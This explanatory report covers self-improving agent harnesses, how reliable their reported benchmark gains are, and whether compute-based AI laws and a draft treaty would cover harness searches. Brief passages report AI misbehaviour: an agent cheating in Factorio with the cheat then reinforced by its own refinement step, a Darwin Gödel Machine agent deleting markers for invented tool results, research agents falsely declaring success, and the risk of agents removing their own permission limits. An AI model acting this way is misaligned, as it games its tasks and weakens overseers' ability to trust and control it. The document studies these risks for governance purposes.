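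The researchers then froze the evolved editing parts and applied them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. In the median run, the original editing part made no progress in 50 rounds, but those that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced much better graders. During evolution they had acquired a lasting memory and a way to track the results of earlier changes. Part of their advantage may have a simpler explanation, since the first grader also scored zero because of its answer format, a problem their ancestors had already solved once. The result is still some of the best evidence that an agent can get better at improving agents. The researchers do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up, and in their main experiments the scoring and the method of choosing parents remained fixed.

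### Reminders and working code

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, used a stricter test than either Meta-Harness or Self-Harness on Terminal-Bench. They kept one group of tasks for finding edits, a second for choosing among them and a third for a final test, and drew the groups from different software projects or simulated users. Claude Opus 4.6 served as both proposer and target. These are the final test scores, in percent:

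| Benchmark | Starting harness | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (a simulated phone assistant) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to large software projects) | 37.3 | 42.5 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (40 tasks) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 50.0 |

Meta-Harness hardly improved on the starting harness, but Park and colleagues were testing a rival's method and had to adapt it to GAIA2. Results for their own method, AutoSaddler, also varied between searches, with a second, independent search on GAIA2 ending at 58.6.

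They divided the edits into text, such as instructions and reminders, and code, such as a new tool or a change to the agent's loop. When Claude could edit anything, 91.5 percent of its edits were text. It rarely built new tools, even though those edits passed their first test 83 percent of the time, more often than any other kind. AutoSaddler therefore begins with a phase that allows only code edits. Text and code edits repaired about the same share of failures, but text edits were about twice as likely to break something that had worked, at 17 percent compared with 8 percent for code.

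Checking edits on separate tasks mattered most. Without this check and the review of each edit's effects, AutoSaddler's GAIA2 score fell to 50.6, below the starting harness. In that version, Claude added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary message tool, which disrupted many unrelated tasks. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) chooses practice tasks by repeatedly returning to the kinds of failure that seem most instructive, which added 4.4 points on GAIA2 and 7.5 on Terminal-Bench compared with a fixed task order.

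### Prime Agent: editing in the middle of a task

The optimizers above finish a harness before anyone uses it. Prime Agent, which the company Prime Intellect released in August 2026, changes parts of its harness as it works. The model operates in a Python session where it can store data, run tools and start copies of itself. From time to time, a refinement step reads the record of the work so far and makes a small edit to the agent's notes, memories, reusable procedures or descriptions of helper agents. The basic prompt stays fixed, and a bad edit can be undone.

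Claude Opus 5 with the Prime Agent harness scored 95.5 percent in the best of three runs on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules. The human expert baseline is 95.4 percent, and the published score for Opus 5 without this harness is 30 percent. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Prime Agent* that comparing the two Opus 5 scores does not isolate the effect of the harness, because the 30 percent comes from outside their experiment. People also designed most of Prime Agent, so the score is better evidence for the value of a good harness than for self-editing. Soon afterward, NVIDIA reached 100 percent with Opus 5 in its own agent system, and Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reached the same score with GPT-5.6. Bedi also reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4 percent by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written.

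The harness mattered much less on a task closer to AI research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent tries to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a set level of performance. Karten and colleagues compared Prime Agent with other harnesses on three models and found little effect on the final records relative to the noise. The harness did change how the agents worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code, but its records were not clearly better.

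Prime Intellect also describes a case where refinement reinforced the wrong behavior. In Factorio, a game about building factories, the agent found a command that put materials directly into its machines and used it despite regular reminders not to cheat. The refinement step then saved and improved the cheating methods, as it had been doing with legitimate building methods.

### From harness to weights

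All these systems leave the model's weights unchanged. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines harness editing with model training. One agent writes the first harness, a second performs the task, and a third reads the results and decides whether to edit the harness or train the model that performs the task. The AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, finds the direction interesting but the evidence provisional. The model being improved was gpt-oss-120b, while the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the harness and made the decisions, and the comparison methods were weak.

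Other projects also pair harness edits with training. *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* describes a system in which harness changes alone produced an average gain of 14.5 percent on three benchmarks, and training the model added another 4.7 percent. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a small model (8 billion weights) both to solve tasks and to edit its harness. The model performs about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification without a stronger proposer.

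A harness can also influence weights less directly, through the records of an agent's runs. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how a model with a good harness completes tasks that it would fail alone, and how the developer can then train the next model on the records of those runs. Suppose the phone company's billing agent often overlooks credits, and a new harness adds a step that checks for them. If the company trains a model on conversations from the new harness, that model may check for credits even in a harness without the extra step.

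Lee, Xu and colleagues study only the first half of this process, finding a better harness for a given task, and do not train a model on the records. Their harness is a written plan giving each agent's role and instructions, the information agents pass to each other, and the order of steps. An agent carries out the task with the current plan, and a language model compares the result with the previous one. Another model call then revises the plan using the history of these comparisons. Each round needs one new run and one comparison, whereas comparing every pair of ten candidate plans would take ten runs and 45 comparisons. The researchers wanted a method that needs few runs partly because an earlier study had found that harness searches do not consistently beat simple repeated attempts once the resources used by the search are counted.

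They tested the method on 30 invented machine-learning projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, each of which required a complete set of working code. After a few rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 at a "high" reasoning setting won more comparisons than at more expensive settings, and cost up to 60 percent less. The revised plans mainly improved what information each agent received, and the agents did not write more. However, language models judged both the revisions and the final results, so the method may have partly optimized for what such judges prefer.

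*Harness-S* (2026) carries out the second half. It runs a model in several related harnesses, and when the model fails on a task in the basic harness, it may succeed in another. Training then transfers the successful behavior into the model. The set of harnesses is fixed, so the method absorbs good harnesses but doesn't search for new ones. Prime Intellect expects large gains from training a model to work with Prime Agent, which no one had done when Prime Agent was released. A cap on training compute would count the operations in any of these training runs, but not those in the harness search that improved the training data.

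### Where self-improvement could begin

Weng argues that recursive self-improvement begins with optimizing the harness, as general methods replace hand-written rules, and is unlikely to begin with a model directly rewriting its own weights. In Weng's account, a mature harness lets agents do the research that produces a better model, which then needs a simpler harness. Many harness improvements may eventually become part of the model's own behavior, much as models came to need fewer prompting tricks, but the connection to outside tools and information would remain.

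A more skeptical reading is that these agents are mostly repairing software. MiniMax's stuck-agent warning and the hyperagents' corrected answer format removed obstacles to abilities the models probably already had. A harness also has only so many faults to repair. Self-Harness doubled Qwen's overall score on Terminal-Bench from a bare starting harness, whereas Meta-Harness raised Opus's score by less than two points from a harness that experts had already tuned. If most edits are repairs, the gains from repeated editing should level off rather than compound. Hyperagents are the main evidence against this view, because their way of making edits improved and carried over to another task.

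Weng's route requires only a harness good enough for agents to do useful research on models, not endless harness gains. Ordinary repairs could be enough for that. The model's ability may be the harder requirement. Weng points to STOP, where only GPT-4 gained from repeated self-improvement, and concludes that intelligence is still the core. According to *Harness Self-Evolution*, a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues found that a model's skill at writing harness updates does not reliably predict how much it gains from them. A model could therefore write good updates and still gain little from them.

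Research is also harder to score than a terminal task. Weng describes an experiment by Trehan and Chopra in which agents with a minimal harness tried to turn four research ideas into papers. They completed one. Among other problems, the agents drifted from the proposed method to easier ones when the work got difficult, and declared success after noisy or failed experiments. A loop that rewards convincing papers could make these problems worse.

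For this reason, Weng wants scoring and permission controls kept outside the part of the system that an agent can edit, with people reviewing important decisions. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent had already deleted the markers for invented tool results, and an agent that can rewrite its whole harness may also be able to remove its own permission limits.

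## How large the gains are and whether they carry over

A research restriction needs to cover harness searches only if they make AI systems substantially more capable. Reported gains range from less than two points, for Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 4.6, to more than 30 for some agents that rewrite their own harness. Luck is the simplest of several reasons a reported gain can be larger than the real one.

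### The best of 20 equal prompts

In the billing example, luck made the best of 20 equally good prompts look about 12 points better than it was. A larger test reduces this false gain. If each of the 20 prompts has a true accuracy of 80 percent and the optimizer tests it on 100 tasks, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

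or 4 points. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 prompts score below some level is the chance for one prompt, raised to the 20th power. Since $0.966^{20}$ is about 0.5, the best score has an even chance of passing the level that a single prompt stays below 96.6 percent of the time. On a bell curve, that level is 1.82 standard errors above the true accuracy:

$$80 + 1.82 \times 4 \approx 87.3$$

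The winning prompt therefore looks about 7 points better than it is. With 100 prompts the false gain would be about 10 points, and with 20 prompts and 400 tasks it would be under 4. Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so their scores differ less by chance and the false gain is usually smaller.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested the open model gpt-oss on 198 science questions with different prompts and settings. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. An optimizer could easily have reported the best of these prompts as an improvement.

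### Other benchmarks and other models

A held-out test removes this bias, but if its tasks come from the benchmark used in the search, a harness may still have adapted to that benchmark's format, tools and scoring. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) also tested their harnesses on benchmarks not used in the search.

Their system, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), borrows ideas from the methods that keep a neural network from memorizing its training data. The proposer may edit any part of the harness, but RRSI limits how many separate edits it can combine in one candidate. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is approximately

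$$b_t = b_{min} + (b_{max} - b_{min}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

If the limit starts at five edits and ends at one, it is three at the halfway point. Early candidates can try several coordinated changes. Later candidates have fewer edits, so it is easier to tell which one helped.

RRSI also makes candidates harder to accept. Before the search, the researchers run the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. They call this variation the noise band, $\delta$. A candidate $H'$ must then satisfy

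$$\hat{S}(H') \ge S^* - \delta$$

where $\hat{S}$ is its measured score and $S^*$ is the best score so far. This prevents a long series of small losses, each of which could pass for noise. A candidate that uses more tokens also needs a gain large enough to justify the cost, and the proposer gets a list of parts that have stopped helping so that it can delete them.

RRSI gained 14.1 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.0 with Claude Opus 4.8 on the command-line tasks used in the search. The same harnesses gained only 2.2 and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs. Separate searches with Opus on legal and engineering tasks produced gains of 3.5 to 4.7 points on four other benchmarks not used in those searches.

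Xia and colleagues also compared RRSI with earlier optimizers, including Meta-Harness, *HarnessX* (2026) and *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026). Every search used the same 120 legal tasks and started from the same harness. The table gives the change in score, in points.

| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
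| *HarnessX* | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI without its limits | +3.4 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

All five methods did about equally well on the other legal tasks, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly have distinguished them. They differed only on other kinds of professional work. The researchers were comparing their own method, RRSI, with its rivals, and part of its gain came from extra computation, since its harness used 55 percent more tokens per task than the starting one. The comparison of RRSI with and without its limits is more convincing, because the less restricted search scored higher on the tasks used in the search and lower on others.

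Moving a harness to another model gives similarly mixed results. Park and colleagues optimized harnesses for a simulated phone assistant with Claude Opus 4.6, then ran them with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Their own AutoSaddler harness raised Haiku's score by 5.6 points, from 30.0 to 35.6 percent, while the harnesses from GEPA and Meta-Harness raised it by 1.4 and 0.2 points.

### Comparison with repeated attempts

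A harness search also uses a lot of computation, which a developer could instead use to try each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches on Terminal-Bench with three models, using Agentic Harness Engineering as the search method and allowing each approach five attempts per task.

When the benchmark's tests could be used to identify a successful attempt, five independent tries with the starting harness solved 82.0 percent of the tasks on average. The evolved harness solved 69.7 percent on a single try, slightly more than the starting harness's 67.6 percent, and 79.0 percent when any of five tries could count. When the model had to judge its own attempts without the tests, repeated attempts solved 72.3 percent, while the evolved harness solved 67.4 percent, slightly less than the starting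 harness.

This comparison leaves out that a developer searches for a harness only once but has to make repeated attempts on every new task. That should favor a good harness, but only if it also helps on new tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose the best harness on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after the search. *Agentic Harness Engineering* had reported a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 percent on the benchmark and strong generalization across tasks and models. A test on 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, but the result does not support the claim of strong generalization.

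Wang and colleagues suspect that a better harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve. They found much larger gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the agent could edit its harness during each game, for example by writing a tool to compare one screen with the next. Editing raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, with the same limit on the number of actions. The agent adapted each harness to the game it was playing, so the experiment did not test whether that harness would help in another game.

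### A test on unfamiliar games

Lehmann and Vahdati ran that test in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). Each model used a standard coding agent to build its own ARC-AGI-3 harness from a nearly empty folder. After the harness played five development games, the model studied the records and revised the harness, then repeated the process once. The researchers ran all three versions on those five games and on 20 others that had not been used for feedback.

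The study tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three runs of each. The 27 runs involved 81 versions of a harness and 2,025 evaluations. A game's score, out of 100, depends on how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it does so compared with people.

After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but by 2.80 on the unfamiliar ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain on unfamiliar games runs from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35. On those games, nine of the 27 harnesses gained more than five points, three lost more than five, and the other 15 changed by five points or less. In one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, better memory and action budgeting raised the score from 29.2 to 53.6 at about the same cost. In another, the model's revisions cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44.0 to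 22.0.

The models could have kept the old version of a harness, but they never did. If a developer had instead kept whichever of the three versions scored best on the five development games, the average gain on unfamiliar games would have been 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but the result is consistent with what Xia and colleagues and Park and colleagues found about the value of rejecting edits.

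The study does not prove that self-revision fails, because it could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Ten runs of one unchanged harness gave scores with a standard deviation of 4.0. The study also used only two revisions, compared with 20 to 40 rounds in RRSI. However, the average gain was small even though scores had room to improve. With Claude Opus 5, a harness people helped develop scored 100 on every public game, while the revised harnesses Opus built for itself averaged 40.0 on the 20 unfamiliar ones.

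### Answers and shortcuts in the code

The crudest way to raise a search score is to write the answers into the harness. To prevent this, RRSI has a separate model check each proposed edit before testing and reject any that contain task names, specific values or answers from the benchmark. If the check came after the test, a candidate with leaked answers would have an inflated score, and later rounds of search could build on it.

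Answers can also reach a harness indirectly. Agentic Harness Engineering normally includes an "explore agent" that looks outside the experiment for harnesses others have already tuned for the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched it off to measure what the search learned from its own feedback. An improvement from the explore agent may be real, but it would be wrong to credit it to self-improvement.

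*Bad Genius* (2026) deals with subtler shortcuts that may be missed by reading the code for answers. In a document search benchmark, the file names or the order of the search results may indicate where the answer is. A harness that relies on file names will lose its advantage if someone renames the files. In a multiple-choice test, writing "Answer: C" so that the scoring program can read the reply is legitimate, but preferring C because the right answer is often there is a shortcut. The paper's remedy is to change such features without changing the task, then check whether the evolved harness's score drops more than the original's.

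### Compute-equivalent gain

Even a gain that passes all these tests is hard to compare with the training limits in a treaty, because one is in points and the other in arithmetic operations. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs better with some enhancement, and a model without it would need compute $C'$ to perform as well, the compute-equivalent gain is

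$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer was a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and math, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The tools therefore improved its scores on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Training it to use the tools took only about 0.1 percent as much compute as its original training.

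Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5. They estimated a gain of more than 10 for an agent harness called LATS on a set of short programming problems, although it needed about 80 times as much inference. If a treaty capped training at $10^{25}$ operations, a harness with a gain of 5 would let a model at the cap perform like one trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$, but perhaps only on one kind of task, whereas more training usually helps across many.

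These estimates describe the models of 2020 to 2023. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. The baselines were weak by today's standards. For instance, they estimated a gain of more than 9 from prompting a model to reason step by step. Current reasoning models do this without a special prompt, so a developer can no longer get that gain by adding one.

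### What evaluators measured in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements mostly compare harnesses by score or cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best agents on SWE-bench with the strongest models in a minimal harness, for models released up to October 2025. A good harness helped most in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent, and its advantage later seemed to shrink. The institute could not tell whether harnesses were becoming less important, the benchmark was running out of hard problems, or harness developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

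Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores on the same family of tasks by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared those two commercial products with its own simpler harnesses. It found no clear difference in time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7 percent of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent with GPT-5. The commercial harnesses may do better in their usual setting, where a person checks in on the work.

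Changing the harness can affect cost much more than scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses. The tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, but pass rates differed by at most 8 points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed 18 models on a public leaderboard that tests models in more than one harness. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general harness to one built for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100, which they equate to roughly two years of ordinary progress in the cost of running models. But a harness that helped some models hurt others, and one built for a single benchmark may not work elsewhere.

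Weaker models can depend on the harness far more. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison in which three lightweight coding models were each run with six harnesses, and one model's success rate on real software bugs varied by up to 44 points across the harnesses. The effect of a harness therefore depends heavily on the model, the task and the starting harness. METR's result suggests that the best models of early 2026 needed little more than a simple loop for many well-defined software tasks.

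### New capability or hidden ability

If searches mostly add capabilities that the model lacks, their gains should persist as models improve. If they mostly uncover abilities that the model already has, stronger models should gain less, and a new model should soon show the same abilities in a simple harness. Researchers use the term absorption for a new model making an elaborate harness unnecessary in this way.

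ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of absorption. *Schema* (2026) reports that a new harness raised the scores of four model configurations from 1.2–20.2 percent to 86.1–99.2 percent, and concludes that the models could already understand unfamiliar environments. Lehmann and Vahdati report that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent with a simple harness that mainly preserved its reasoning between moves. The games are public, so some models may have encountered them in training.

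*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests a reason for absorption, as a hypothesis for future work. Companies now train models inside coding agents, rewarding them for planning, running code and fixing errors over many steps. This training may prepare a model for agent work well enough that it no longer needs a specialized harness.

Comparisons across models partly support the uncovering view. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), OpenCode, a full-featured coding harness, beat a minimal one by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max but by 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. In *HarnessX*, the weakest model gained most on three benchmarks, including 44 points on simulated household tasks. On a customer service benchmark, however, that model started at 93.5 percent and gained only 1.1 points, while the stronger GPT-5.4 gained 14.5. Some of the apparent absorption may occur because a model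 with a high score has less left to gain. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a ten-model study in which harness gains shrank with stronger models on bug fixing but grew on open-ended software work.

Absorption might also be incomplete for theoretical reasons. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out each step of a harness but not represent the whole computation. Suppose a harness has a model try a path through a puzzle, check it, and go back when it fails. A second model of the same size, trained to copy the finished solutions, may not be able to reproduce this search. It might need more weights or more reasoning steps.

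*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that the parts of a harness that fix a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. The value of dividing work between agents, or of limiting how much each one has to read, doesn't obviously depend on how strong the model is. Some harness will always be necessary for a task longer than the amount of text a model can take in at once.

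Storing knowledge in a harness does not guarantee that the model can use it. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a strong model filled a harness with programs and notes while solving visual puzzles, but the weaker Qwen could not use them on new puzzles. Without training, Qwen solved 18 of 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simple loop. After training that changed its weights and taught it, in part, how to operate the harness, it solved between 47 and 52.

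The uncovering view better fits the evidence on most of the edits that automated searches have produced so far, such as reminders, format fixes and recovery from errors. These edits would still matter under a research restriction. Absorption requires a new model, so if a treaty stopped large training runs, existing harnesses would no longer become obsolete in the same way. Harness searches would then be one of the main ways left to improve AI systems. Their gains might eventually run out, but *Schema* raised scores by more than 75 points without changing the model's weights, so a model can have a lot of ability left to uncover.

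## 2023 to 2025: rules written around training runs and human researchers

From 2023 to 2025, lawmakers and treaty drafters wrote AI rules with training runs and human researchers in mind, so whether a rule covers a program that searches for a better harness often depends on the rule's exact wording.

An early example is a 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap, which would require member states to ban AI systems that took more than $10^{24}$ operations to develop and regulate those above $10^{21}$. The draft also defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, methods, architectures or techniques that lowers the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or makes AI more capable. A better harness would seem to qualify, because it makes an AI system more capable.

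However, the term never appears again. The draft neither bans nor monitors algorithmic improvements. It only cites them, with new prompting techniques as an example, as a reason for states to meet every year and review the cap. Because the treaty would also ban possessing and using systems above the cap, states could respond to a dangerous new prompt by lowering the cap far enough to outlaw the model it works on. But this would take the model away from everyone, including people who use it only for harmless tasks such as answering billing questions. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. That ban would cover a harness that turned an existing model into either one, if a state could recognize what the harness had done.

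### What the laws of 2025 count

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also defines what it covers by training. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier model is one that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. Even if a new harness counted as a material modification, as a lawyer might argue, the law would only add the computation used to find the harness to the model's total.

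SB 53 does not restrict research, but some of its duties can extend to harnesses once a model has passed the threshold. Developers must submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and those risks depend partly on the harness. By January 1, 2027, the department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favor counting compute, since no one can know before training how much a harness will later add. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this may require another law.

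The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language, or images or video from text, usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations. Above $10^{25}$, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, and its provider must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

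The Commission also says that a provider should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 training examples and uses only the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. But it may leave out compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead researchers to a more efficient training method.

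This exception is written for experiments that a person learns from. Suppose a company has an agent run a thousand small experiments, find a better training method and write it directly into the code for the next model. On a literal reading, the exception does not apply because no human has learned anything, and the company has to count the experiments. If a researcher instead reads the agent's report and makes the same change by hand, the company can leave the experiments out of the count. The Commission probably did not intend this difference. Its list gives examples that it may revise, and the guidelines are not binding.

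A firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used for the original training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this threshold is high in order to spare most firms that adapt a model. By this test, a harness that doubles a model's score on a hard benchmark is not a significant change, while a large training run could be one even if it achieves nothing. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, so it could still take a large gain from a harness into account.

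The table lists the compute thresholds in these rules, along with those in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| Rule | Operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty of 2023 | $10^{21}$ | States regulate the system |
| | $10^{24}$ | States ban it |
| EU guidelines and AI Act | $10^{23}$ | The model usually counts as general-purpose |
| | $10^{25}$ | The law presumes systemic risk |
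| SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | The model counts as a frontier model |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{22}$ | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the training |
| | $10^{23}$ | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| | $10^{24}$ | Ban on any training run |

A harness search uses so little computation that counting it would make almost no difference. For many large language models, the Commission estimates training compute as

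$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Running a model takes about a third as much per token, or $2PD$, because it leaves out the step that works out how to adjust the weights. A Meta-Harness search of 60 harnesses at 10 million tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, takes roughly

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 6 \times 10^{8} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$$

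operations. This is below every threshold in the table and about a millionth of California's.

### The draft agreement's limits on training

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but limits how much more they can train them.

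Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, whether by gradients or by "other search/learning methods". The draft gives weights and biases as examples of parameters. A harness optimizer searches over text and code instead, so its search is not a training run, and only the draft's restrictions on research could cover it.

### Does Article VIII cover a harness?

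Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase capabilities or reduce the compute needed
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

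None of these describes a harness search, which is not a method of training. Article II's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" also supports leaving it out, because the definition excludes any method that does not change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". No other article uses that exact phrase, but a company's lawyers would surely cite the definition to explain what "methods for training" means.

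The notes that accompany Article VIII are much broader. Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable, including work on better algorithms for inference. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold, which matches roughly two years of ordinary progress. A future invention that makes much better use of inference could arrive with as little warning.

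The article's opening sentence favors the broader reading. It restricts research by its effect, and the four kinds of research follow the word "includes", so the list need not be complete. A harness method that made existing models far more capable at everything would probably be covered, while one that added two points on a benchmark would not. Even so, a rule with criminal penalties should make this explicit rather than leave readers to infer it from the notes. MIRI's later *Summary*, published in May 2026, repeats the phrase about training methods and does not mention inference algorithms.

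The draft creates an international technical body with a research division that can clarify or change what counts as restricted research. In an urgent case, the head of the body could immediately extend the restriction to harness searches for up to 30 days. Keeping it in place longer would require approval from the coalition's governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

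### Exemptions, classes of research and "any entity"

Article VIII exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Without that condition, a company could describe an agent that invents better AI as a scientific application, because AI research is itself a kind of scientific discovery.

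The research division would classify all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but the government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Each state "prohibits and prevents" banned research by "any entity within its jurisdiction". States must also not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying controlled tools or chips.

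The draft does not define "entity". Lawyers would normally read it as a person or organization, and no country treats an AI agent as either. But the state has a duty to prevent the research, whoever or whatever carries it out. If an agent does banned research on a company's servers, the state has failed to prevent it, and the company has at least hosted it. Scher and colleagues explain that they listed so many forms of assistance to cover work split between countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. If an agent replaced the employee, the states where the company and the chips are located would still have the same duties.

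### Article IX: interviews, jobs and accidental discoveries

The draft's enforcement provisions, in Article IX, depend much more on human researchers. Each state would have an agency that keeps in contact with people working close to restricted topics, tells them where the boundaries are, and penalizes those who cross them. The United States and China would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics and monitor where they work. They could also place auditors inside selected organizations, including former AI companies.

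One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which since 1994 has helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so they would not sell their skills to other governments. Tracking jobs made sense for nuclear weapons because a weapons program needs experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Many of these people could run a harness search, since Churchill's version of a prompt optimizer took only 110 lines of code.

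The case for such a ban rests largely on deterrence. *Why a research ban?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private. It argues that outlawing their publication would still deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. The rest would lose most of their funding, and police and intelligence agencies could deal with them. The 99.9 percent figure is a guess, but the basic point is sound because most researchers want a legal career, and a ban would slow them down considerably.

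Automated research weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. A prison sentence deters an agent's owner as much as it deters any other researcher. But the argument also depends on the 0.1 percent who break the law getting little done without colleagues or funding. If one of them can run a hundred agents, the number of people still doing research is no longer a good measure of how much research is happening.

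The drafters knew this could happen. They wanted the halt to begin before AI systems could automate AI research, and in August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference alone. That assumption is much less safe now that the agents of 2026 can rewrite their own harnesses and run machine-learning experiments.

Article IX does have one provision that suits automated research well. Each state would set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted research. A restricted discovery by an agent might look inadvertent to the company that runs it.

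### Four cases

The phone company's search for a better billing prompt is the easiest case. It is research on a specific application, which the draft permits and even encourages. Adding a line to the prompt explaining that credits are negative amounts does not improve an AI system's general abilities. But a search on one application can find something more general, as Xia and colleagues' search on legal tasks did. If the billing search found a much better way for any agent to check its own work, the exemption would no longer clearly apply. The company could not know in advance that this would happen and would have little reason to test for it afterward.

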